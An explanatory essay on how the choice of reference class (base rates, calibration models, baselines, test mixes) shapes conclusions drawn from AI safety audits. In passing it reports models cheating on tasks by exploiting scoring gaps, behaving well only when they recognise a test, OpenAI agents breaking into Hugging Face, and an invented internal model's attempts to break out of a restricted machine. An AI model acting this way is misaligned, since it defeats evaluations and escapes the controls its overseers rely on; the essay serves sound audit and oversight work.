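# Choosing the Reference Class When Judging an AI Developer's Safety from Audits

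## What a safety audit compares, and with what

An AI safety audit is an examination of an AI developer's models, practices or safety claims by someone independent of their development. Audits focus mostly on developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harms considered range from cyberattacks that criminals carry out with a model's help to models acting outside their instructions. People read an audit report to find out whether the developer is safe, but to judge that from a test result, they need to compare it with something, such as other developers, earlier models, models that testers know to be unsafe, or the world without AI. Choosing that comparison is a version of the reference class problem in statistics, and competent auditors can choose differently.

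### Who audits, and what a result looks like

AI auditing grew out of modern financial auditing and safety auditing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the first to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors, and the second to the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution. In both, an outsider checks conduct against a standard written beforehand. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, similarly define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against articulated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. They consider auditors independent if they are separate from the engineers who built the system, so a team inside the company can qualify.

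In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter definition: a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They wrote that by that definition frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Audits in the looser sense happen all the time, but the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous one, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

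Auditors examine what a model can do, how it behaves, the safeguards around it, and how the company runs its safety work. OpenAI announced a pilot covering some of these areas on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other organisations' work. The evaluation nonprofit METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which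 a model learns from rewards) for misbehaviour. Transluce, another nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the research company Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

The independence of these audits is disputed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessing team and chooses which staff they may talk to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 days or more. Terms like these also affect the comparison, because whoever sets the scope decides which cases an auditor sees.

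An audit's result is often a percentage. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models, measured how often different models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Whether 4.1% is good depends on the comparison and on how much harm each failure does. It looks excellent beside 62.8%, but it is about five times the lowest rate, and nobody would accept it if each failure meant a hospital losing its records.

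*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a paper from an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, acknowledges that a figure such as 5% unsafe responses does not by itself indicate high or low risk. The benchmark ties all but one of its grades to a reference model. A model that responds unsafely 5% of the time earns "moderate-low" if the reference model does so 10% of the time, but "moderate-high" if the reference model does so 2% of the time. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) instead uses absolute grades that a reader can interpret without looking at other models' results.

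### One aircraft, several crash rates

A passenger who wants to know the chance that her flight will crash can look up the crash rate for all airliners, for her aircraft's make, or for her airline over the past ten years. In this invented example, the rates are one crash in 5 million flights for all airliners, one in 8 million for the make and one in 2 million for the airline. All three rates are correct, and her aircraft belongs to all three groups, but her estimated risk is four times as high if she uses the airline's rate instead of the make's.

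A reference class, or comparison class, is the group of cases to which someone assigns the case at hand, to judge it by frequencies in the group. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described how a single event fits into many classes, which give it different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates the metaphysical question of whether a single event has one true probability from the epistemic question of which class a person should use, given that the answer depends on the class. Auditors have to deal with the epistemic question whatever they think about the metaphysical one. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing a class but haven't agreed on one.

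The passenger has one question and needs one class. An auditor needs a class in four different places.

### One passed audit, four questions

"Safe" first needs a definition that lets evidence count against the claim that a model is safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety engineers describe a risk by the probability of a violation and the severity of its consequences. A usable definition needs both. On this reading, a model is safe if serious failures of a kind listed in advance stay below a stated rate under stated conditions of use. The claim that a model is safe is then a hypothesis that can turn out false. The definition allows some failures, since no test can establish that a model will never fail.

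Larkspur, an invented developer, sells an AI assistant for office work. The company claims that its model causes fewer than 3 serious failures per 1,000 tasks, where a serious failure is an action that the user did not authorise and cannot undo. An outside team tests the model on 10,000 tasks, half of them short office questions and half long jobs that the model carries out on a computer by itself. The team counts 20 serious failures, all in the long jobs, for an overall rate of 2 per 1,000. If the true rate across this mix of tasks were exactly 3 per 1,000, the team would see 20 or fewer failures less than 4% of the time, so the model passes.

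The *base-rate class* is the group whose share of safe developers or models indicates how likely Larkspur's model was to meet the limit before anyone tested it. The group could be Larkspur's own earlier models, all models of similar ability, or all models trained by the same method. Gray Swan's spread from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests how far apart the starting estimates might be. Incident records are another source, but they are easy to misread. In a lawsuit reported by ITPro, California's attorney general counted 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". Turning that count into a rate requires knowing how many deployments it covers, and comparing it with other developers requires searching their records equally hard.

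An unsafe model might also have passed. The 4-in-100 figure above accounts only for chance in sampling, not for graders who overlook failures or models that behave better when they recognise a test. To account for those, the team needs a *calibration class*, meaning systems whose safety status it already knows and on which it has run the same audit. Suppose the team has 50 models that it knows to breach the limit, and the audit flags 30 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of unsafe systems that it flags, is 60%, and the other 20 unsafe models passed, as Larkspur's did. If 45 out of 50 safe models also pass, a pass is 2.25 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. This figure, the likelihood ratio, determines how far the pass should move an estimate from the base rate. It depends on which 50 unsafe models the team picked, because models with crude planted faults are presumably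 easier to catch than models that conceal what they do.

Even with a correct estimate of the risk, the team needs a *baseline*, a state of affairs to compare it with, before it can judge whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack on some country would be 2.0% without any AI, is 2.6% with the models now on the market, and will be 2.7% once Larkspur's model is added. The absolute risk, with no baseline subtracted, is 2.7%. The marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk at the baseline, so it is 0.7 percentage points if the baseline is the world without AI and 0.1 points if it is today's market. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says it is unclear, for many risks from AI, whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include a company's own systems or only its competitors'. *A Methodology for Quantitative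 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without language models as its baseline and notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no baseline of that kind.

Developers face the same choice in safety cases, the structured arguments they use to defend a claim of safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes comparative arguments, that a system behaves no worse than a comparator, from risk-based arguments, that its risk is within tolerable bounds. At 0.1 points, Larkspur could probably make the comparative argument against today's market. Whether it could also make the risk-based argument depends on how much risk someone decides to tolerate.

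The last class is the *test situations*, meaning the tasks, prompts and settings that the audit sampled. Larkspur's 20 failures all came from the 5,000 long jobs, a rate of 4 per 1,000 for such work. If long jobs make up 10% of what customers ask for, the model will fail 0.4 times per 1,000 tasks in use. If they make up 90%, it will fail 3.6 times per 1,000 and exceed the limit it met in the audit, even if the team did everything else right. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to generalize results beyond the settings of the test, and the usual way of reporting them doesn't help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or only on the share of outcomes that pass or fail, and it warns against reading that share as the probability of real-world harm.

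### Where arguments cross

People often confuse two of these questions when they argue about audits. Larkspur's defender says the model is no riskier than the ones everybody already uses. A critic answers that most models of this type have turned out to misbehave. The defender is talking about the baseline and the critic about the base rate, so both may be right, and they may not disagree about any fact.

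A more technical confusion concerns models that notice they are being tested. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they thought they were talking to employees of AI labs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors must sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced by sampling random interactions, because that won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both men are discussing the situations in which a model is tested, and neither proposal supplies a calibration class. An auditor who read only real conversations could still pass unsafe models if the graders missed half of the failures in those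 conversations.

People also infer that a developer is safe because its model is safe. A developer is safe if its models and practices, including models it uses only internally, keep the risk of serious harm below a stated limit. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught this, since the incident arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. So Larkspur could sell a safe assistant while running a more capable model unmonitored on its own servers. It could also own a dangerous model and guard it well enough to stay below the limit. An audit of one product would miss both the unmonitored model and the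 safeguards. The newsletter writer thezvi complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessments in the November pilot checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

People who keep all these questions apart still choose different classes. The main positions are these:

- Auditors should compare a new model with the models already in use and ask what it adds.
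- The baseline should stay fixed, at the world without AI or at an absolute limit on total risk, however the market moves.
- A developer's base rate should come from a narrow class, meaning its own past models or its closest peers.
- The base rate should come from a broad class of developers, or from partial pooling, which combines a developer's own data with the class average and weights them by how alike the members are.
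- A pass should count for little until auditors have run the same audit on systems that they know to be unsafe.
- The cases in the class should be whole developers, with their practices and internal models, because safe models don't add up to a safe company.

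## How one audit result supports different conclusions

Auditors who agree on a test result can still disagree about whether the model is safe, because each of them uses the result to revise an earlier estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance that a model is safe is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 0.25. In this form, the rule is:

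odds of safety after the result = odds of safety before the result × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base-rate class, and the likelihood ratio comes from the calibration class. Changing either class changes the conclusion drawn from the same audit result.

### One pass and three base rates

The audit of Larkspur, the invented developer, had a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 because 20 of the 50 unsafe models passed it. Suppose Larkspur's model also passes a better audit, which only 10 of the 50 unsafe models pass. Safe models still pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones now pass 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5.

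Three auditors accept all these figures but take their base rates from different reference classes. Anna looks at models trained by the same method, of which 20% were safe. Ben looks at all models of similar ability, of which 50% were safe. Chloe looks at Larkspur's own earlier models, of which 90% were safe.

Anna can work out her answer by counting. Out of 1,000 models like those in her class, 200 are safe, and 180 of these pass. The other 800 are unsafe, and 160 of these pass. So 340 models pass, and 180 of them, or 53%, are safe. With the formula, her odds rise from 0.25 to 1.125 (0.25 times 4.5), which is also a probability of 53%. Ben's odds rise from 1 to 4.5, or 82%, and Chloe's rise from 9 to 40.5, or 98%.

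Anna thinks the model is about as likely to be safe as not, and Chloe is almost sure it is safe, though they agree about everything that happened in the audit. Chloe's odds that the model is safe were 36 times Anna's before it passed and still are, because evidence that they both interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same number. Enough of this evidence would bring them both near certainty, but one audit provides far too little.

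A failed audit shows how much the base rate can matter. Safe models fail 10% of the time and unsafe ones 80%, so a fail divides the odds that a model is safe by 8. If Larkspur's model had failed, Chloe's odds would have dropped from 9 to 1.125, the same as Anna's odds after a pass.

### The same pass with different unsafe models

The auditors could also keep their base rates and change the calibration class. Suppose the team replaces the 50 unsafe models with ones that recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The table gives the probability that Larkspur's model is safe given that it passed, if safe models still pass 90% of the time.

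| Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Anna (20% before) | Ben (50% before) | Chloe (90% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 52.9% | 81.8% | 97.6% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 36.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 19.1% | 48.6% | 89.5% |

When unsafe models pass an audit as often as safe ones, a pass is no evidence of safety, and auditors should all keep their initial estimates. A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) defines a thing as "blite" if it is black and examined before a certain date, or white and not examined before then. Every black raven examined so far fits "all ravens are blite" as well as it fits "all ravens are black". A model that behaves well only when tested is like a blite raven, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish it from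 a safe model.

In the last row, a pass is slight evidence against safety. This could happen if safe models sometimes fail because of harmless mistakes, while models that conceal something are careful on every test. The team can't determine which row applies from the audit of Larkspur's model alone, so it needs evidence from other models.

Chloe has less reason than Anna to care which row of the table applies. The best audit in the table and the worthless one are less than 8 percentage points apart for Chloe, but 33 points apart for Anna. This might explain some of the impatience on both sides when auditors argue about calibration. People who already trust a developer gain little from a better audit, so the argument can look pedantic to them.

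### Two meanings of "confirm"

A developer may announce that an audit confirmed the safety of its model. In the philosophy of science, "confirm" has two meanings, which depend on different reference classes. Evidence can confirm a claim by raising its probability or by leaving it above some required level. The Stanford entry sets that level at one half, though it notes that some set it higher. Its example is a positive test for a very rare disease, which makes the disease more probable but may still leave it improbable.

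The two meanings are easy to mix up. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used both in different parts of the same book. Fitelson and Hawthorne report in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that he acknowledged this in the second edition, after Karl Popper criticised the first.

A pass raises the probability that a model is safe if safe models in the calibration class pass more often than unsafe ones. This holds for any base rate, unless the auditor was already certain. But the base rate affects whether the probability reaches a required level, so that depends on both classes. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a model is safe (odds of 19). Anna starts at odds of 0.25, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 76. If safe models pass 90% of the time, no more than about 1.2% of unsafe models may pass. Ben needs a ratio of 19, which allows about 4.7% of unsafe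 models to pass. Chloe needs a ratio of only 2.1, which allows about 43%.

So a rule that demands 95% confidence without naming a base-rate class says almost nothing about how good the audit must be. With a ratio of 4.5, one pass is enough for Chloe, but Ben would need two and Anna three. These counts assume that each pass is fresh evidence. If the unsafe models that fool the first audit also fool the second, multiplying by 4.5 again counts the same evidence twice. The Stanford entry makes a similar point using the hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants supports the hypothesis more than finding it in tigers and lions, because tigers and elephants are less alike and so less likely to share a gene by chance. Likewise, a second audit should add more evidence if it uses a different method to look for failures.

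A pass can also lower the probability of safety but leave it above the required level. If 98% of the base-rate class is safe and 95% of unsafe models pass, a pass lowers the probability from 98% to 97.9%. The developer could truthfully say that its model met the regulator's 95% requirement after the audit, even though the pass was weak evidence against the model's safety.

If confirming a claim means leaving it more probable than not, a pass and a fail can both confirm it. Chloe's probability for the claim is 98% after a pass and 53% after a fail, so a developer could claim confirmation whatever the auditors found. This can't happen when confirming means raising the probability, because if a pass raises it, a fail must lower it. Some theorists have therefore dropped the first meaning. That seems too strong for regulators, who need to know whether a model is probably safe enough, but they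 shouldn't credit the audit with confidence that came from the base rate.

How strongly a pass supports safety also depends on how support is measured. The pass with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises the probability of safety by 33 percentage points for Anna, 32 for Ben and 8 for Chloe. If support is measured by the likelihood ratio itself, it is 4.5 for all three. Philosophers still disagree about the best measure, and some think different measures capture different things. The likelihood ratio has a practical advantage for an audit report because auditors can estimate it without settling the base rate, and each reader can then apply it to their own.

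### When an instance counts against the rule

In the table, a pass counts against safety only when unsafe models pass more often than safe ones. Learning of a pass can count against safety even when unsafe models pass less often, if it also reveals something about the population the case came from. Philosophers worked out this reasoning while debating the raven paradox.

Intuitively, a black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a white shoe is an instance of the second claim. So if every instance of a claim supports it, and whatever supports a claim equally supports any logically equivalent claim, a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black. Carl Hempel, the philosopher who published this paradox in 1937, accepted the conclusion and thought it seemed absurd only because people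 bring in other things they know.

Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, rejected the idea that an instance of a claim always supports it. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. A bird picked at random from all the birds in our world turns out to be a black crow.

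The chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. The black crow therefore favours the second world, where not all crows are black, by a factor of about 10. Someone who began with even odds should now think it only about 9% likely that all crows are black.

Good explained why this seems wrong by separating two pieces of evidence, that the bird is a crow and that the crow is black. With his figures, learning that the bird is a crow counts against "all crows are black" by a factor of about 10, because crows are rarer in the world where they are all black. Learning that the crow is black then counts in favour by a factor of only 1.001, because nearly all the crows in the other world are black too. People who expect a black crow to support the claim are considering its colour but overlooking the evidence from finding a crow at all.

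Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that this example did not address his principle. He had meant that the statement "this is a crow and it is black" supports the claim when considered alone, whereas the example adds a great deal of information about the two worlds. He thought it obvious that a longer statement can count against a claim even if it contains a supporting instance, as "this crow is black and that one isn't" does. For the same reason, he held that an object supports a claim only under a particular description. A black crow with an albino sister supports "all crows are black" if it is described only as a black crow, but refutes it if the description includes the sister.

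Good (1968), in *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*, tried to meet this demand by imagining a newborn baby with perfect logic and no experience. The baby thinks it very unlikely that any crows exist, and so very likely that all crows are black, since that claim is true if there are no crows. If crows do exist, they may well come in several colours. Seeing a crow, even a black one, should therefore make the baby less confident that all crows are black.

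Fitelson and Hawthorne call this second example "rather lame", because Good had no theory of what evidence supports without any background knowledge. They accept his first example as decisive against the claim that instances give support whatever else we know. They also think the philosopher Patrick Maher later found a sound counterexample to Hempel's own version, although most Bayesians today doubt that support without any background knowledge makes sense. In one of Maher's examples, the universe contains just two objects, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a raven and a 1 in 10 chance of being black. Finding that one is a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 99.85% to 89.95%, because the other object is now much more likely to be a raven, and it may not be black.

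Auditors always have some background knowledge, so they don't need to settle what follows without any. Given background knowledge, Good's example holds, and Hempel didn't deny its arithmetic. The Stanford entry gives sufficient conditions for a black raven to support the rule that all ravens are black. One is that the probability of coming across a raven doesn't depend on whether the rule is true. Good's example breaks that condition because the world with a white crow has ten times as many crows as the world where all crows are black.

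### Black crows in an audit

Suppose a regulator orders audits mostly after accidents, so that 5% of safe developers and 50% of unsafe ones are audited. Out of 1,000 safe developers, 50 are audited and 45 pass. Out of 1,000 unsafe developers, 500 are audited and 100 pass. Of the 145 developers that passed, only 45, or 31%, are safe. A member of the public who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being safe should therefore lower that estimate after learning that it was audited and passed.

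The evidence has two parts, as Good's does. Being audited divides the odds that the developer is safe by 10, and passing multiplies them by 4.5. The auditor already knows that the developer was audited, so she starts at 9%, the share of audited developers that are safe, and the pass raises her estimate to 31%. She is right to say that the pass raised her confidence, and the newspaper reader is also right to say that the news lowered his. Fitelson and Hawthorne draw this distinction between what a fact supports given something already known and what the two facts support together.

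This also makes "audited and passed" a poor label for comparing developers. In the example, 66% of the unaudited developers are safe, more than double the share among those that passed. The audits did no harm and gave accurate information, but the regulator used them on developers that were more likely to be unsafe. If careful developers volunteered for audits and careless ones avoided them, the comparison would favor those that passed. In either case, an auditor has to know how developers came to be audited before comparing those that passed with the rest.

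Good's numbers also fit an audit of a company's internal logs. Suppose Larkspur claims that its monitoring software blocks every attempt by its internal model to break out of a restricted computer. Either the software blocked 100 attempts and missed none, or it blocked 1,000 and missed one. In both cases the logs also hold a million ordinary sessions. An auditor opens a session at random and finds a blocked attempt. This is about 10 times as likely in the second case, because blocked attempts are more common there, so the finding is evidence against Larkspur's claim, even though Larkspur might present it as another success for the software.

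If the auditor staged the attempts herself, she would learn nothing about how often they happen. Each block would support the claim that the software never fails, but it would be very weak evidence if the alternative is software that misses 1 attempt in 1,001. It would take about 700 blocked attempts in a row to double the odds that the software never fails. Staged attempts test the monitoring, while random logs also show how often the model makes attempts. A company's safety depends on both, so neither kind of sample can replace the other.

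### Safer overall and worse in both groups

The way auditors combine test situations can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose they test Model X and a second model on chat tasks and on agent tasks, in which a model acts on a computer by itself. The figures are invented.

| | Chat failures | Agent failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
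| Comparator | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 94 of 1,000 (9.4%) |

X fails less than a third as often overall, but it fails more often at both chat and agent work. With counts this small, chance alone could explain the gaps within each group, so we will assume these rates are exact. The reversal remains under that assumption, and it is not an arithmetic error.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups disappears or reverses when someone divides the data into subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. In one survey it cites, only 12% of university students recognised that a pattern can hold in every subgroup without holding in the whole.

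An overall rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by the size of each subgroup. Chat makes up 90% of X's tests, so its overall rate is 0.9 times 1% plus 0.1 times 20%, or 2.9%. Chat makes up half of the comparator's tests, so its rate is half of 0.8% plus half of 18%, or 9.4%. X looks safer because agent tasks, which are far harder for both models, make up only 10% of its tests and 50% of the comparator's.

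The reversal disappears if both models face the same mix of tasks. With half chat and half agent work, X would fail 10.5% of the time and the comparator 9.4%. With nine chat tasks for every agent task, X would fail 2.9% of the time and the comparator 2.5%. Auditors who control the tests can therefore avoid the problem by giving every model the same mix. The Stanford entry cites simulations in which reversals appeared in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables, but warns that this figure depends on how the data arise. Developers who choose their own tests don't choose at random, and a pass mark gives them a reason to pick a favorable mix. If regulators passed any model with a failure rate below 5%, X would pass and the comparator would fail on their original task mixes.

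Which figures to use depends on the question. Someone asking which model is safer at a given kind of work should compare failure rates within that group, where the comparator is safer. A customer considering replacing the comparator with X should weight each group by its share of the customer's own work. If that work is half chat and half agent tasks, the switch would raise the failure rate from 9.4% to 10.5%. An insurer predicting how many failures each model will cause per 1,000 tasks should use the overall rates, provided that customers really use X mostly for chat and the comparator equally for both. X would then cause fewer failures, but only because its customers give it easier tasks.

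Dividing the results into groups sometimes hides a real difference between the models. Suppose instead that both models received the same 1,000 requests, and that each could either answer in chat or take over the user's computer. X took over the computer 100 times and the comparator 500 times. The table would look the same, but the mix would now result from how the models behave. X causes fewer failures partly because it acts on its own less often, and comparing the models only within groups would ignore that. For these requests, 2.9% against 9.4% is the right comparison of how often the models fail, although X may also get less done.

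The Stanford entry explains this in terms of causes. If something outside the model, such as the tester's choice, determines which tasks it gets, auditors should compare results on the same kind of task. If the model's own behaviour determines which tasks it gets, and auditors want to know the model's whole effect, they shouldn't separate the results by kind of task. Auditors can't tell which situation they are in from the results alone, so they have to know how the tests were set up.

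Dividing the data into groups also misleads when cases move between them. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, while the average fell in every group of students with similar school grades. The Stanford entry attributes this to more generous grading, which moved the best students in each group up to the next one, where they were weaker than average. Similarly, if a rating body relaxes its standards and moves the best "high-risk" models into the "low-risk" group, the average failure rate can rise in both groups even though no model has changed.

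Readers can reweight an audit's results for their own use if the auditor publishes more than an overall failure rate, including the rate for each kind of task, the number of tests behind each rate and who chose the mix of tasks.

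## The case for comparing with models already in use

In the last example, the comparator for Model X was given. In a real audit someone has to choose one, and the obvious candidates are the developer's previous model and its competitors' current models. Either choice replaces the question of whether a model is safe with the easier question of whether it is less safe than what people already use.

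### Why comparisons are easier

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument for comparing. It is a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. To measure the absolute risk of either the process or the system, an assessor has to know which of its decisions were right, and often nobody does. A court that keeps a defendant in custody never finds out what he would have done on bail. A supplier's fraud may come to light years after someone approved the contract. Having three experts spend five hours each on every paper a journal receives would cost far too much. Some organisations could track how accurate their human reviewers are but prefer not to.

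Chen and colleagues therefore assess only the marginal risk, looking for signs of a difference that don't depend on knowing the right answers. Assessors can compare how consistent the two systems are when someone repeats or rewords a question, how capable they are at the same tasks, and how they do against each other in games, such as trying to change the opponent's mind. One system ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the two can't be ranked until someone runs more tests.

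In the case study, two people score each application an organisation receives, and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants a language model to replace one of the two. It has no record of which applications deserved to succeed, so it can't measure how often a pair of humans gets one wrong. It can still check whether a human and a model together behave less consistently than two humans do.

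Comparisons also help in estimating harm from AI misuse, because unknown quantities can cancel. Suppose the yearly harm from misuse of a model is the number of people who try to misuse it, times the share of attempts that succeed, times the average damage. Nobody knows the first or the last. But if both are the same for two models, and tests show that 6% of attempts succeed with the new model and 3% with the old one, then misuse of the new model does twice as much harm, whatever their values.

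This gives the ratio of the two risks, but the marginal risk is the difference between them, and the unknown quantities don't cancel in a subtraction. Doubling a risk of 1 in a million adds another 1 in a million, while doubling a risk of 1 in 100 adds a percentage point. So anyone who calls an increase small needs at least a rough estimate of the total risk, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

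The measures in MARIA are also indirect, since a model that gives the same dangerous answer every time is perfectly consistent. And the framework assumes that the existing process carries an acceptable risk, though Chen and colleagues concede that people often accept a process only because it hasn't failed badly or because they have nothing better. That assumption seems fair for an office that has reviewed applications for decades, but it is much more questionable for an AI model that has been on the market for eight months.

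### The developer's own earlier model

A developer knows its previous model better than any other model it could compare against. It can run the old and new models on the same tasks, with the same settings and graders, and it has records of what happened when customers used the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

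The customer records are probably the most valuable part, because they show how well the audit predicts failures in use. Larkspur, the invented developer, promises fewer than 3 serious failures per 1,000 tasks, and its new model had 2 per 1,000 in the audit. Suppose its previous model had 2.5 per 1,000 in the same audit but 5 per 1,000 across millions of customers' tasks, perhaps because the customers' tasks were harder. If the new model's failure rate also doubles in use, it will have 4 serious failures per 1,000 tasks. That is better than the old model but still breaks Larkspur's promise, and an auditor who looked only at the new model would have missed the problem.

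The forecast depends on the gap between test and use staying the same. If the new model is better at recognising tests, the gap will be wider. Customers may also give a more capable model harder jobs, or stop checking its work and so report fewer of its failures.

Comparing a new model with an earlier version can make it look worse than its score alone would suggest. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested small models that anyone can download. One family, Alibaba's Qwen3, has a "thinking" mode that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Switching this mode on, with the model otherwise unchanged, raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested. At the second-smallest size, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes but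 not at the largest, where it was 1.7 percentage points.

They also tested successive stages of OLMo 3, whose makers publish the intermediate versions. In the branch that learns to follow instructions, the starting model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The share fell to 4.8% after training on example answers, then rose to 9.8% by the end of training. The finished model therefore gave unsafe answers less than a third as often as the starting model, but about twice as often as the intermediate one. A developer that can choose which version counts as the predecessor can report the more favorable comparison, so auditors should choose the predecessor before they see the results.

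The same experiments support matched testing. Latif and colleagues used several automated graders and warn that one grader's rates aren't interchangeable with another's. Rates for two models tested by the same team are therefore easier to compare than rates from different companies' reports.

### Competitors' models

The argument for comparing with competitors is that only added harm matters. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's poorly guarded model, strict safeguards on a second model of equal ability would do little to stop him. They would still block some legitimate requests and use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. If the safeguards don't make the world any safer, the developer could spend the money it spends on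 them on something that does.

Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

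Many leading developers make such comparisons. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the London nonprofit GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked at the 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Version | Role of other models |
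|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust its security levels if public models of similar ability had weaker security |
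| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back that up. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier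 RL Training*. OpenAI still used the framework in September, when *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, partly moved away from tying its safety protocols to what other developers do. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September 2025 but kept the clause about security. It still argued that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

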